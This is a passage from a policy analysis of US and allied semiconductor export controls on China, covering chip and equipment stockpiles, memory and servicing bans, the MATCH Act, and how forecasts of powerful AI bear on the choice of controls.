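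The higher figure for SMIC probably includes its 14-nanometre lines. In 2023 an industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month on its 14- and 7-nanometre lines, with about a third used for 7-nanometre chips. If that third, about 12,000 wafers, is comparable with Nikkei's figure, China's 7-nanometre output has grown by at most 25 percent a year since 2023. The earlier stock-and-flow model assumed 50 percent growth without controls and 10 percent under effective equipment denial, so this estimate falls between the two. China would have to more than double its output each year to reach 100,000 wafers in two years. If it succeeds, the present controls will have failed to limit volume.

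Most of China's 7-nanometre wafers may be going into phones. CSIS estimated that one wafer holds 550 of Huawei's phone processors, and industry analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024. At a 50 percent yield, that many phones would need about 18,000 wafers a month. AI chips need far fewer. A wafer holds about 140 Ascend 950 dies. If 40 percent of them work, each wafer makes 28 finished chips, at two dies per chip. Epoch AI expects roughly one million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would need a little under 3,000 wafers a month.

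These numbers are rough, and phone processors' share would be smaller if their yield were higher. They still suggest that China could make many more AI processors by making fewer phone processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe the shortage of 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. But Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit on Huawei's output. If so, extra processors would not become finished AI chips.

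### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have bought far more tools than they could use at once. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. McGuire reports that China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. At the earlier rate, buying 90 would have taken about five years.

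Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023, according to an estimate reported by Hindustan Times. The estimate probably covers only the more capable models, because ASML's head in China told TMTPost (2023) that the company would have nearly 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in the country by the end of 2023.

Buyers had months of warning before the controls took effect. The Dutch government agreed to new limits in March 2023 but did not apply them until September, and it let ASML deliver already licensed machines until 1 January 2024. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The US government had also said it would update its controls every year, which gave Chinese companies another reason to buy early. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that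 by July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, were telling investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

These stocks could considerably delay the effect of a new ban. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would own enough advanced DUV machines to process more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 and 7 nanometres. If Nikkei's figure for current output is right, SMIC may be able to increase its 7-nanometre production without buying more lithography machines, as long as it can get the other tools and improve its yields. A complete ban on DUV sales in 2027 might therefore have little effect on China's supply of AI chips before the end of the decade.

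But stockpiling can only delay the effect. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese factories will eventually install all the equipment they bought, and the more they expand, the sooner they will have to buy again.

### Which chips the controls hold back

So far, equipment denial has constrained only the advanced part of the Chinese chip industry, although its supporters say it constrains the whole industry. Even in the advanced part, it has held back some products much less than others.

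AI processors are among the chips worst affected by equipment controls, because they need high density and their large dies have low yields. Phone processors are easier to make. Huawei's phone sales fell from 240 million in 2019 to roughly 40 million in 2023, mainly because it lost access to TSMC's factories. Access to finished chips mattered more in that case than access to tools. SMIC can now supply Huawei with phone chips that are about three years out of date, which is good enough for a large domestic business.

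Memory makers have recovered from some setbacks. In December 2022 the United States banned all sales of American technology to YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. YMTC gave up its plan for a 232-layer chip, at least for a time. By late 2023 it was confident enough to restart advanced production, helped by state subsidies, Dutch and Japanese equipment, the American tools it already had, and improved Chinese tools. More than 800 people had also been working since 2019 to remove American products from its supply chain and those of its suppliers, although no important American control applied to YMTC at the time.

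High-bandwidth memory is still scarce in China, but SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the country's leading producer, to increase the number of wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. As of November 2025, CXMT was not on the Entity List. If the forecast is right, the existing equipment controls will have delayed China's production of this memory by only a few years.

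Makers of mature chips, those at 28 nanometres or older, have mostly expanded. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of world production will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. Almost 60 percent of the mature-chip factories that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. The controls may have contributed to this growth. CSIS believes that Chinese companies that could no longer buy the most advanced tools bought more of the older ones.

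SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, has done well under these conditions. Its revenue reached $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, the growth came mostly from products such as power-management chips and parts for optical links, many of them for AI data centres. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter. SMIC can spend its profits from ordinary chips on advanced production that might not pay for itself.

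The claim that equipment denial constrains the whole industry therefore applies to a stricter policy than the one in force. McGuire proposes such a policy, a countrywide ban on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. All advanced factories use wafers of that size, and so do most factories making chips at 90 nanometres or finer. He considers slower growth in China's mature-chip production an advantage because he fears other countries will come to depend on those chips.

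### What a wider ban would cost other countries

A wider ban would also hurt those countries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers. Hindustan Times points out that China could not expand this production without new DUV machines, and that buyers of older types of memory are counting on new Chinese factories to bring down high prices.

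The industry has little spare capacity to absorb such a loss. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and Hua Hong ran slightly above its rated limit. Companies elsewhere could build more factories, but each would take about two years, and possibly longer while toolmakers have long order books. These companies have also avoided investing in mature chips because they feared a Chinese glut. A ban would remove much of that fear, so the worst shortages would probably last a few years. During that time, carmakers in countries whose governments had no part in choosing the policy, such as India or Brazil, would pay higher prices.

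A narrower ban would avoid most of this cost but would be easier to evade. A DUV machine that prints 28-nanometre chips can also print 7-nanometre ones, and CSIS cites claims by SemiAnalysis that SMIC bought tools for 28-nanometre production and used them for 7-nanometre production. Other industry sources told CSIS that these claims were false for complete machines.

### Do equipment controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

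The substitution objection applies to tools as well as chips. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

Other estimates differ but also show a rise. For 2023, CSIS put the share at 9.6 percent and Bernstein put it at 15 percent. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) gives 25 percent for 2024 and 35 percent for 2025. Some of the disagreement may come from what analysts count. In 2023 a Chinese investment bank reported that domestic toolmakers had won almost half of all orders, but Fuller found that the bank had counted machines rather than their value and had left out many of the most advanced factories.

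The 2026 CSIS paper argues that the controls caused much of this rise by coordinating Chinese demand. Beijing had subsidised Chinese toolmakers for years, but chipmakers still preferred foreign machines because an unproven tool can ruin a factory's yield. This held back the toolmakers, who need customers to use their machines in production to find the faults. When the controls threatened to cut off foreign supplies, many chipmakers had a reason to risk using Chinese tools at the same time.

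This makes the substitution objection stronger for tools than for chips, at least on the demand side. Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, so losing Nvidia as a competitor did little to raise its output. Chinese toolmakers, however, lacked customers willing to try their products, and the controls helped them find some. The usual argument from timelines treats substitution as a drawback only of denying chips, which seems to be a mistake.

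Gregory Allen, who wrote the earlier CSIS paper on allied controls, replies that China was determined to replace foreign tools anyway. A 2015 government roadmap set a target of 30 percent Chinese equipment for 14-to-20-nanometre production by 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before the 2022 controls and somewhat more slowly afterwards. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies more eager to buy local tools. But they also made such tools harder to develop, because until October 2022 Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts.

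Allen's evidence stops in 2024, and on most estimates the Chinese share has risen quickly since then. The argument about coordinated demand fits these later figures better. Long waits for foreign machines have probably also contributed to the rise, and would have done so even without controls.

Chinese toolmakers have gained sales mostly in mature production, so their rising share doesn't mean that China will soon be able to make AI chips without foreign tools. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. In 2023, experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the kinds of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. That proportion has surely grown, but one missing kind of machine can stop production. The controls are therefore likely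 to make foreign toolmakers lose their Chinese sales of ordinary equipment long before China can replace the machines that are hardest to make.

### Do toolmakers need their Chinese revenue?

Opponents of stricter controls also argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps Western and Japanese toolmakers ahead. In 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron still depend on China for a larger share of their revenue than ASML does.

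Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, gave the best reply in July 2024, when he told analysts that "it is the global demand for wafers that drives our modeling". If China cannot make a chip that the world wants, someone else will buy the machine and make it. Dassen was trying to reassure investors, but sales since then support him: China's share of ASML's business has roughly halved since 2024, while the company's total sales have grown.

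His reasoning is weaker for older tools. Few companies outside China have wanted to build mature-chip factories, so a toolmaker that lost its Chinese customers might wait years for others to replace them. The loss would also hurt more in a slump than in the present boom. Toolmakers can probably afford to lose their sales for advanced production in China, but a ban covering most mature production could reduce their research budgets.

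Allen adds that every machine sold to China gives Chinese engineers something to copy. China's attempt to build an EUV machine suggests he is right to worry.

### China's EUV prototype and the way around it

Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine, according to CSIS. The team included former ASML engineers, who used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. A laboratory can build a prototype from salvaged parts, but a manufacturer would need its own supply of mirrors, lasers and hundreds of other components to produce such machines in series.

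Forecasts of when China will have usable machines differ by about a decade. The 2015 roadmap called for domestic production before 2030. Epoch AI thinks China will probably not succeed in building advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years from matching his company's best technology, which would be 2034 to 2039.

Past promises are a reason to doubt the earlier dates. Chinese state media reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, would launch a 28-nanometre machine by the end of 2023. Fuller advised caution at the time because similar reports over several years had not led to any machine in mass production. China can learn from ASML's work and will not need the 17 years ASML took, but it would still have to make the machines reliable, build them in numbers and teach chipmakers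 to use them. China therefore seems unlikely to produce AI chips on a large scale with its own EUV machines before the mid-2030s.

Huawei is also trying to do without EUV. It plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first AI chip to use the method is due in 2030. According to Epoch AI, export controls do not cover many of the tools needed to bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these tools, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year.

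Stacking is much harder with AI processors than with phone chips. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, only about one in eight stacks of two 400-square-millimetre dies would work if Huawei could not test the dies before bonding them. Nvidia also expects to sell stacked chips by 2028, made from much denser layers. Each of Huawei's stacked chips would use twice as much silicon, so SMIC would need roughly twice the tool capacity to make the same number.

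## Upstream controls that act fast: servicing, memory and materials

Controls on equipment act slowly mainly because a chip factory that cannot buy new machines can keep using its old ones. But the factory uses up chemicals as it processes wafers, and its machines eventually stop if nobody replaces their worn parts. If suppliers withhold chemicals or parts, output falls once the factory's reserves run out.

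The usual rule that upstream controls are slow is therefore really a rule about durable goods. How fast a control acts depends less on a product's place in the supply chain than on how long the buyer can manage without the next delivery:

months of cover = reserve ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from other sources)

A factory with a year's supply of a chemical can run for a year after a control cuts off its supplier. If it can buy half of what it needs elsewhere, its stock lasts two years. If other suppliers can provide all of it, the control never reduces output.

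High-bandwidth memory is a durable good for a data centre, where a stack lasts for years, but a consumable for a chipmaker, which uses several stacks in every AI processor it packages. A ban on this memory therefore cuts the supply of new AI chips while leaving existing ones running.

### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

The fastest known case is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that was about to become one of China's first makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It had built a factory for more than $5 billion and was developing its manufacturing process with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. Days later American prosecutors charged both companies with stealing trade secrets from Micron. (A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.)

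Engineers from the American toolmakers left the factory almost at once, and UMC suspended its part of the work. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would halt production in March because it was running out of supplies. The planned halt was about four or five months after the listing, whereas the EUV ban took four to six years.

But Jinhua was unusually fragile. It had only begun trial production when it lost its tool engineers, imported supplies and technical partner at once. Established Chinese chipmakers coped much better with a similar loss. American toolmakers are also barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, yet SMIC kept expanding and YMTC recovered. Both had experienced staff and could still turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

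### Japan's chemical controls, 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. The materials were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which factories use to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for displays). Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of the photoresist and the polyimide, and over 40 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. A licence could take 90 days, about as long as Korean companies' reserves were likely to last.

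Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to stop production. They drew on their reserves and looked for other suppliers, and Japan began approving shipments in August. Because Japan never withheld the materials for long, the case cannot show how quickly a real embargo would have shut the factories.

Japan's controls on exports to South Korea are better evidence about substitution. Korean companies already knew how to make hydrogen fluoride and mainly needed to purify it further, so they replaced Japanese suppliers quickly. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell by more than three-quarters between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace because its value lies in a recipe that each supplier adjusts to the customer's process. South Korea continued to depend on Japanese companies for it, though some of it came from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Japan lifted the controls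 in March 2023.

A Japanese embargo on photoresist would probably hurt China sooner than any ban on machines. Photoresist usually spoils within about a year, so a factory cannot stockpile it the way Chinese companies have stockpiled DUV machines. But factories making ordinary chips need photoresist too. An embargo broad enough to be hard to evade would therefore disrupt the supply of car and appliance chips within months.

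### High-bandwidth memory since December 2024

Before December 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung, according to CSIS. A US rule issued that month requires a licence for memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the government will presumably refuse to grant one. The rule also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Huawei cannot lawfully buy the memory through an office in Vietnam. Sellers can still ship older, slower stacks to Chinese customers that will not use them for AI.

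The same rule restricts the machines that make the vertical connections inside each stack. The two controls reinforce each other because the ban on memory has its effect once Chinese reserves run out, and the ban on machines slows the production that would replace those reserves.

Huawei had prepared for this by stockpiling about 13 million stacks, according to a 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis. That was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, a year after the rule. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 more 910Cs.

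That forecast is consistent with the 5,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis attributed to CXMT at the end of 2025. Suppose a wafer holds about 550 memory dies, half of them end up in working stacks, and each stack contains eight. CXMT would then make

5,000 × 12 × 550 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.1 million stacks a year

The forecast for 2028 is 100,000 wafers a month, which by the same calculation gives about 41 million stacks, three times Huawei's stockpile. If CXMT comes close to that number, the severe shortage will have lasted two or three years.

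Memory was probably short in 2026, since Huawei's prices were rising and Epoch AI judged that memory limited Huawei's output more than processors did. The severity of the shortage is uncertain, because Epoch AI also expected Huawei to make about a million Ascend 950s that year. Even at four stacks each, those chips would need 4 million memory stacks, twice CXMT's forecast production. Either Huawei's stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected, Huawei found another source, or it will make fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

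The memory ban therefore seems to have taken one to two years to reduce the supply of AI chips. Grunewald's guess that memory controls would fall between chip and equipment controls in speed looks right, though they are much closer to chip controls.

### What toolmakers do after a sale

Chipmaking machines last only because people keep repairing them. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A DUV machine, for example, regularly needs a new laser to produce its light. Servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

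The United States already prohibits Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this work in advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do it, even on machines they can no longer sell to the same customer.

A ban on servicing could also reduce the value of the machines that Chinese companies have stockpiled, because a lithography machine in storage can't make chips until someone has assembled and aligned it. According to AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, the bill now before Congress defines servicing broadly enough to include installation and remote updates.

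### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would extend the American restrictions to allied toolmakers. It has two main parts.

One measure is a countrywide ban on selling China the most important chipmaking machines. The US bill covers "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines", whereas the Dutch government now requires licences only for certain models and customers (Bits&Chips, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The original bill also banned cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed them from the ban. In June, the lead House sponsor, Baumgartner, offered a version that exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

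The other part applies to particular chipmakers. The April bill named SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and restricted equipment, spare parts and technical support for all their factories. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that a subsidiary founded next year would fall under the restrictions automatically. Today the Commerce Department has to assess each subsidiary. Supporters also want to stop these companies from buying tools for an older factory and moving them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

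Allied governments would get time to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would impose American ones on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, BillTrack50 records. The House and Senate texts differ on several points:

| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
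| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |

The table's House text is *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, which Baumgartner (2026) put before the committee. It would expire after five years, and officials would identify the most important machines and factories in an annual review. The Senate terms come from Zhang's coverage of the bill in The Epoch Times.

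By December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who had to consent. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators had not released its final text. They had reportedly softened the servicing provision, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but could sometimes get it.

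The effect of that change, the fastest-acting part of the bill, would depend on how the administration in office decides licence applications. If officials presume denial, the licence requirement will work almost like a ban, but if they review each case on its merits, ASML might continue much of its present work.

Even a strict version would take months to begin. If the president signs the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the Senate's 150 days would end in late May 2027 and its extension in late August. The House's deadlines would fall in late August and late October. Chinese factories could use those months to buy spare parts, which are far easier to store than lithography machines. The House text requires officials who want an extension to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but it does not stop anyone from stockpiling in the first 240 days.

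### Would yields fall within 12 to 18 months?

Arguments for a servicing ban often include a specific forecast. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, states that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It cites no expert, document or measurement for the claim, and does not specify which machines or chips the claim covers.

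Similar forecasts have no better support. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think all the machines would be inoperable within a year. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, warned that they might stop working the next year if the government banned servicing. Both forecasts are about machines breaking down rather than yield falling gradually, so they do not confirm IO+'s figure.

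A servicing ban is unlikely to halt production suddenly. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* says that ASML's immersion DUV machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part, though without parts each would eventually become an "idle boat anchor". Yields could fall sooner, because a machine that has drifted slightly out of adjustment could ruin SMIC's multipatterned layers while still printing 28-nanometre chips well. A servicing ban might therefore hurt AI processors before it hurt the chips that carmakers buy, which would be an advantage over a ban on sales.

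China also has people who can do much of the servicing. In China, ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay and keep fixing the machines for higher pay. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, already install and calibrate upgrades on older DUV machines, as Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML’s older DUV tools* describes.

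Parts are a harder problem. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make the lasers, and it is unclear whether the act would stop them from delivering to a factory that ASML could no longer visit. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements, and unauthorised companies sell copies of many other parts. China has about 340 machines, so its factories could also strip some to repair the rest. Lenses and other precision optics would probably be the hardest parts to replace.

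A year or more is a plausible guess for a factory that loses ASML's help without warning and has few spare parts. But SMIC has had years of warning and would get several more months under the act, so its advanced output seems more likely to decline over several years, with the worst losses on the layers that need the most exact alignment. The experience of American toolmakers' Chinese customers supports this only partly, because lithography machines are harder to maintain than most others and ASML has kept servicing them.

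Suppose, in the earlier stock-and-flow model, that China's chip output under a servicing ban grows for one more year, to 0.75 million H100-equivalents in year 2, while factories use up their spare parts. After that, they cannot add machines, and output falls by a fifth each year as old ones fail. China's total stock of AI computing power in year 5 is then 9.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 27 percent less than without controls, compared with only 12 percent less under a ban on equipment sales.

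Even if output falls by only 5 percent a year after year 2, the loss in year 5 is 24 percent. Most of that loss comes from ending growth rather than from machines wearing out. Whether Chinese engineers can install the machines now in storage may therefore matter more than how long running machines last, although the public argument is about the latter.

A servicing ban would still affect AI more slowly than a chip ban would. If IO+'s figure is right and the act becomes law in December 2026, yields would start to fall between May 2028 and April 2029. Grunewald estimates a lag of one to two years between chips and AI systems, so the ban would first affect Chinese AI between mid-2029 and spring 2031.

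### Dutch objections and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government mainly objects that the United States has no right to decide what a Dutch company may do in China. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. He prefers to judge licence applications one at a time. If the act passes, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

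ASML could face penalties whichever country it obeyed. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it fine foreign companies or freeze their assets for carrying out foreign laws it considers improper. Zhang reports that ASML had already warned investors about "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities".

The company also says that the act would hurt its business, but published estimates of the damage measure different things. According to IO+, ASML's Roger Dassen estimates that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. AllMind AI attributes the same percentages to Bank of America, but for a ban on both immersion machines and services. The second account is more believable, because IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's service revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or about 3 to 4 percent of its sales.

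More importantly, Dassen argues that the act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the House bill, replied that this will happen anyway. He told a Dutch newspaper that "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and then push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also complain that allied companies have taken business that American ones gave up. Moolenaar's committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

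The act could help China achieve its aims sooner, even if Moolenaar is right about what they are. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this. Its author, who writes under a pseudonym and claims 30 years in lithography, thinks that if ASML withdrew, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, would take over the care of its machines. Aishengna could take them apart and, more importantly, collect their operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories cannot see. The author argues that no Chinese competitor will get that access or win customers as long as ASML keeps servicing the machines.

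This argument is partly persuasive, because a factory has little reason to let a rival toolmaker experiment on a valuable machine while ASML keeps it running, and a ban would remove that restraint. But the author also says that lithography has no shortcuts and that China's attempts have failed for nearly two decades. If so, data from older machines would help Aishengna but wouldn't soon make it a manufacturer, because it would still need suppliers able to make lenses, lasers and stages in quantity. The danger also seems greater for DUV machines than for EUV machines, since China has no EUV machines in its factories to study.

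Other opponents want the same pressure on Chinese factories without a statute. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, describes a possible deal in which the Netherlands immediately stops servicing the most capable machines at several advanced Chinese factories and in return stays free to license sales to older factories. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the act with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The Dutch government has not offered such a deal, and the threat of the act may be its best reason to do so. But a deal that took effect within weeks would give SMIC much less time to collect spare parts than a law whose deadline is known eight months ahead.

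## How the expected date of powerful AI changes the choice

Even the servicing ban now before Congress would probably not affect Chinese AI until 2029 at the earliest. That is too late if powerful AI is expected in 2028, but early enough if it is expected in 2040. The choice also depends on what "powerful AI" means, since the phrase covers several events that could happen years apart.

### Which event the timeline runs to

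One such event is the automation of AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that, a company with more chips can run more copies of its AI engineers and test more of their ideas. For this event, a computing advantage matters most in the year or two before it, while developers are building the system, and in the months just after.

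Other people have in mind a decisive lead, one that a rival can no longer close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that AI systems can help to build smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A computing advantage would then have to last from the start of automated research until the rival had fallen too far behind to recover. Nobody knows whether that would take months or many years.

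A third possibility is wide economic use. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on a podcast in February 2025 that training a model "does effectively nothing" by itself, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The economic and military gains come from running the model at large scale, which takes a lot of computing power. If wide use is the event that counts, a country's total stock of chips matters for as long as the competition lasts.

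An equipment control that starts to act in 2030 would come too late to affect the automation of research in 2028, but it could still limit how widely China used the resulting systems in the 2030s.

### Forecasts from 2026

The forecasts in the table differ by more than twenty years. A forecaster's median is the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. The Metaculus dates come from a list of questions that the forecasting website published in July 2026. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

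| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

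The forecasts differ partly because they define powerful AI differently. AI could replace programmers at one company long before it outdid the best lawyers, accountants and managers. But definitions can't explain the whole gap. If Kokotajlo is right about 2028, AI would have to improve very slowly afterwards to need another twenty years to outdo those professionals.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 until the first quarter of 2026. The AI Futures Project later moved its timelines slightly earlier again.

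The heads of AI companies tend to give early dates. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei expected AI with the abilities of a Nobel laureate within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). A year earlier, Amodei had thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Later in 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such AI was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer", which means 2027 or 2028. His forecast has slipped by about a year. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared on the podcast with Patel, said he takes such forecasts seriously but adds a few years because AI executives have different incentives, which gave him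 a date of 2030 or a little later.

### If powerful AI is two or three years away

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei made the best-known argument for denying China chips on a short timeline. He expected powerful AI to require millions of chips, which several American companies would have by 2026 or 2027. China could not make enough good chips by then, so it would have to import them. If it could get them, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time.

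The evidence supports his view of the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had nearly as much computing power in 2025 as all of China.

He underestimated smuggling. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. By his own figures, 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips cost about $1 billion. At that price, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025 would have cost about $13 billion.

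Anthropic made a similar case in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The company expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by then. To do so, the country would have to stop smuggling, foreign data-centre access and "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it would gain commercially from their shortage of chips.

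The earlier calculation of DeepSeek's lag offers a rough check on that claim. Anthropic cites a study's projection that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China if it tightens the controls. If a leading company's effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year, China would be 12 months behind. If it grows 7-fold, the figure that uses the slower growth of global chip sales, the lag would be about 15 months. A 24-month lag would require a 50- to 130-fold advantage. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore seems plausible if Chinese developers have equally good methods, but the upper end would require a much larger gap in computing power than projected.

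Anthropic supports controls on both chips and equipment, although the usual argument implies that people with timelines this short should care about chips and largely ignore equipment. In the company's testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) named advanced chips "and the tools needed to manufacture them" together as the most important factor that governments could control. In its 2028 paper, the company asks for tighter rules on DUV machines and their servicing. Amodei has also endorsed the MATCH Act, although its servicing provisions could have little effect on Chinese AI by 2028. Anthropic takes this position partly because it does not think the competition will end that year. It warns in the paper that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

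In September 2026 Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead over China. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. But American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, as Kumari explains in *AI slow down* (2026). Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

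On this view, denying China chips gives American companies more months for safety work. If the earlier estimate for DeepSeek is right, selling China enough chips to double the computing power of its best laboratories would cut three or four months from the period in which American companies could go slowly without falling behind.

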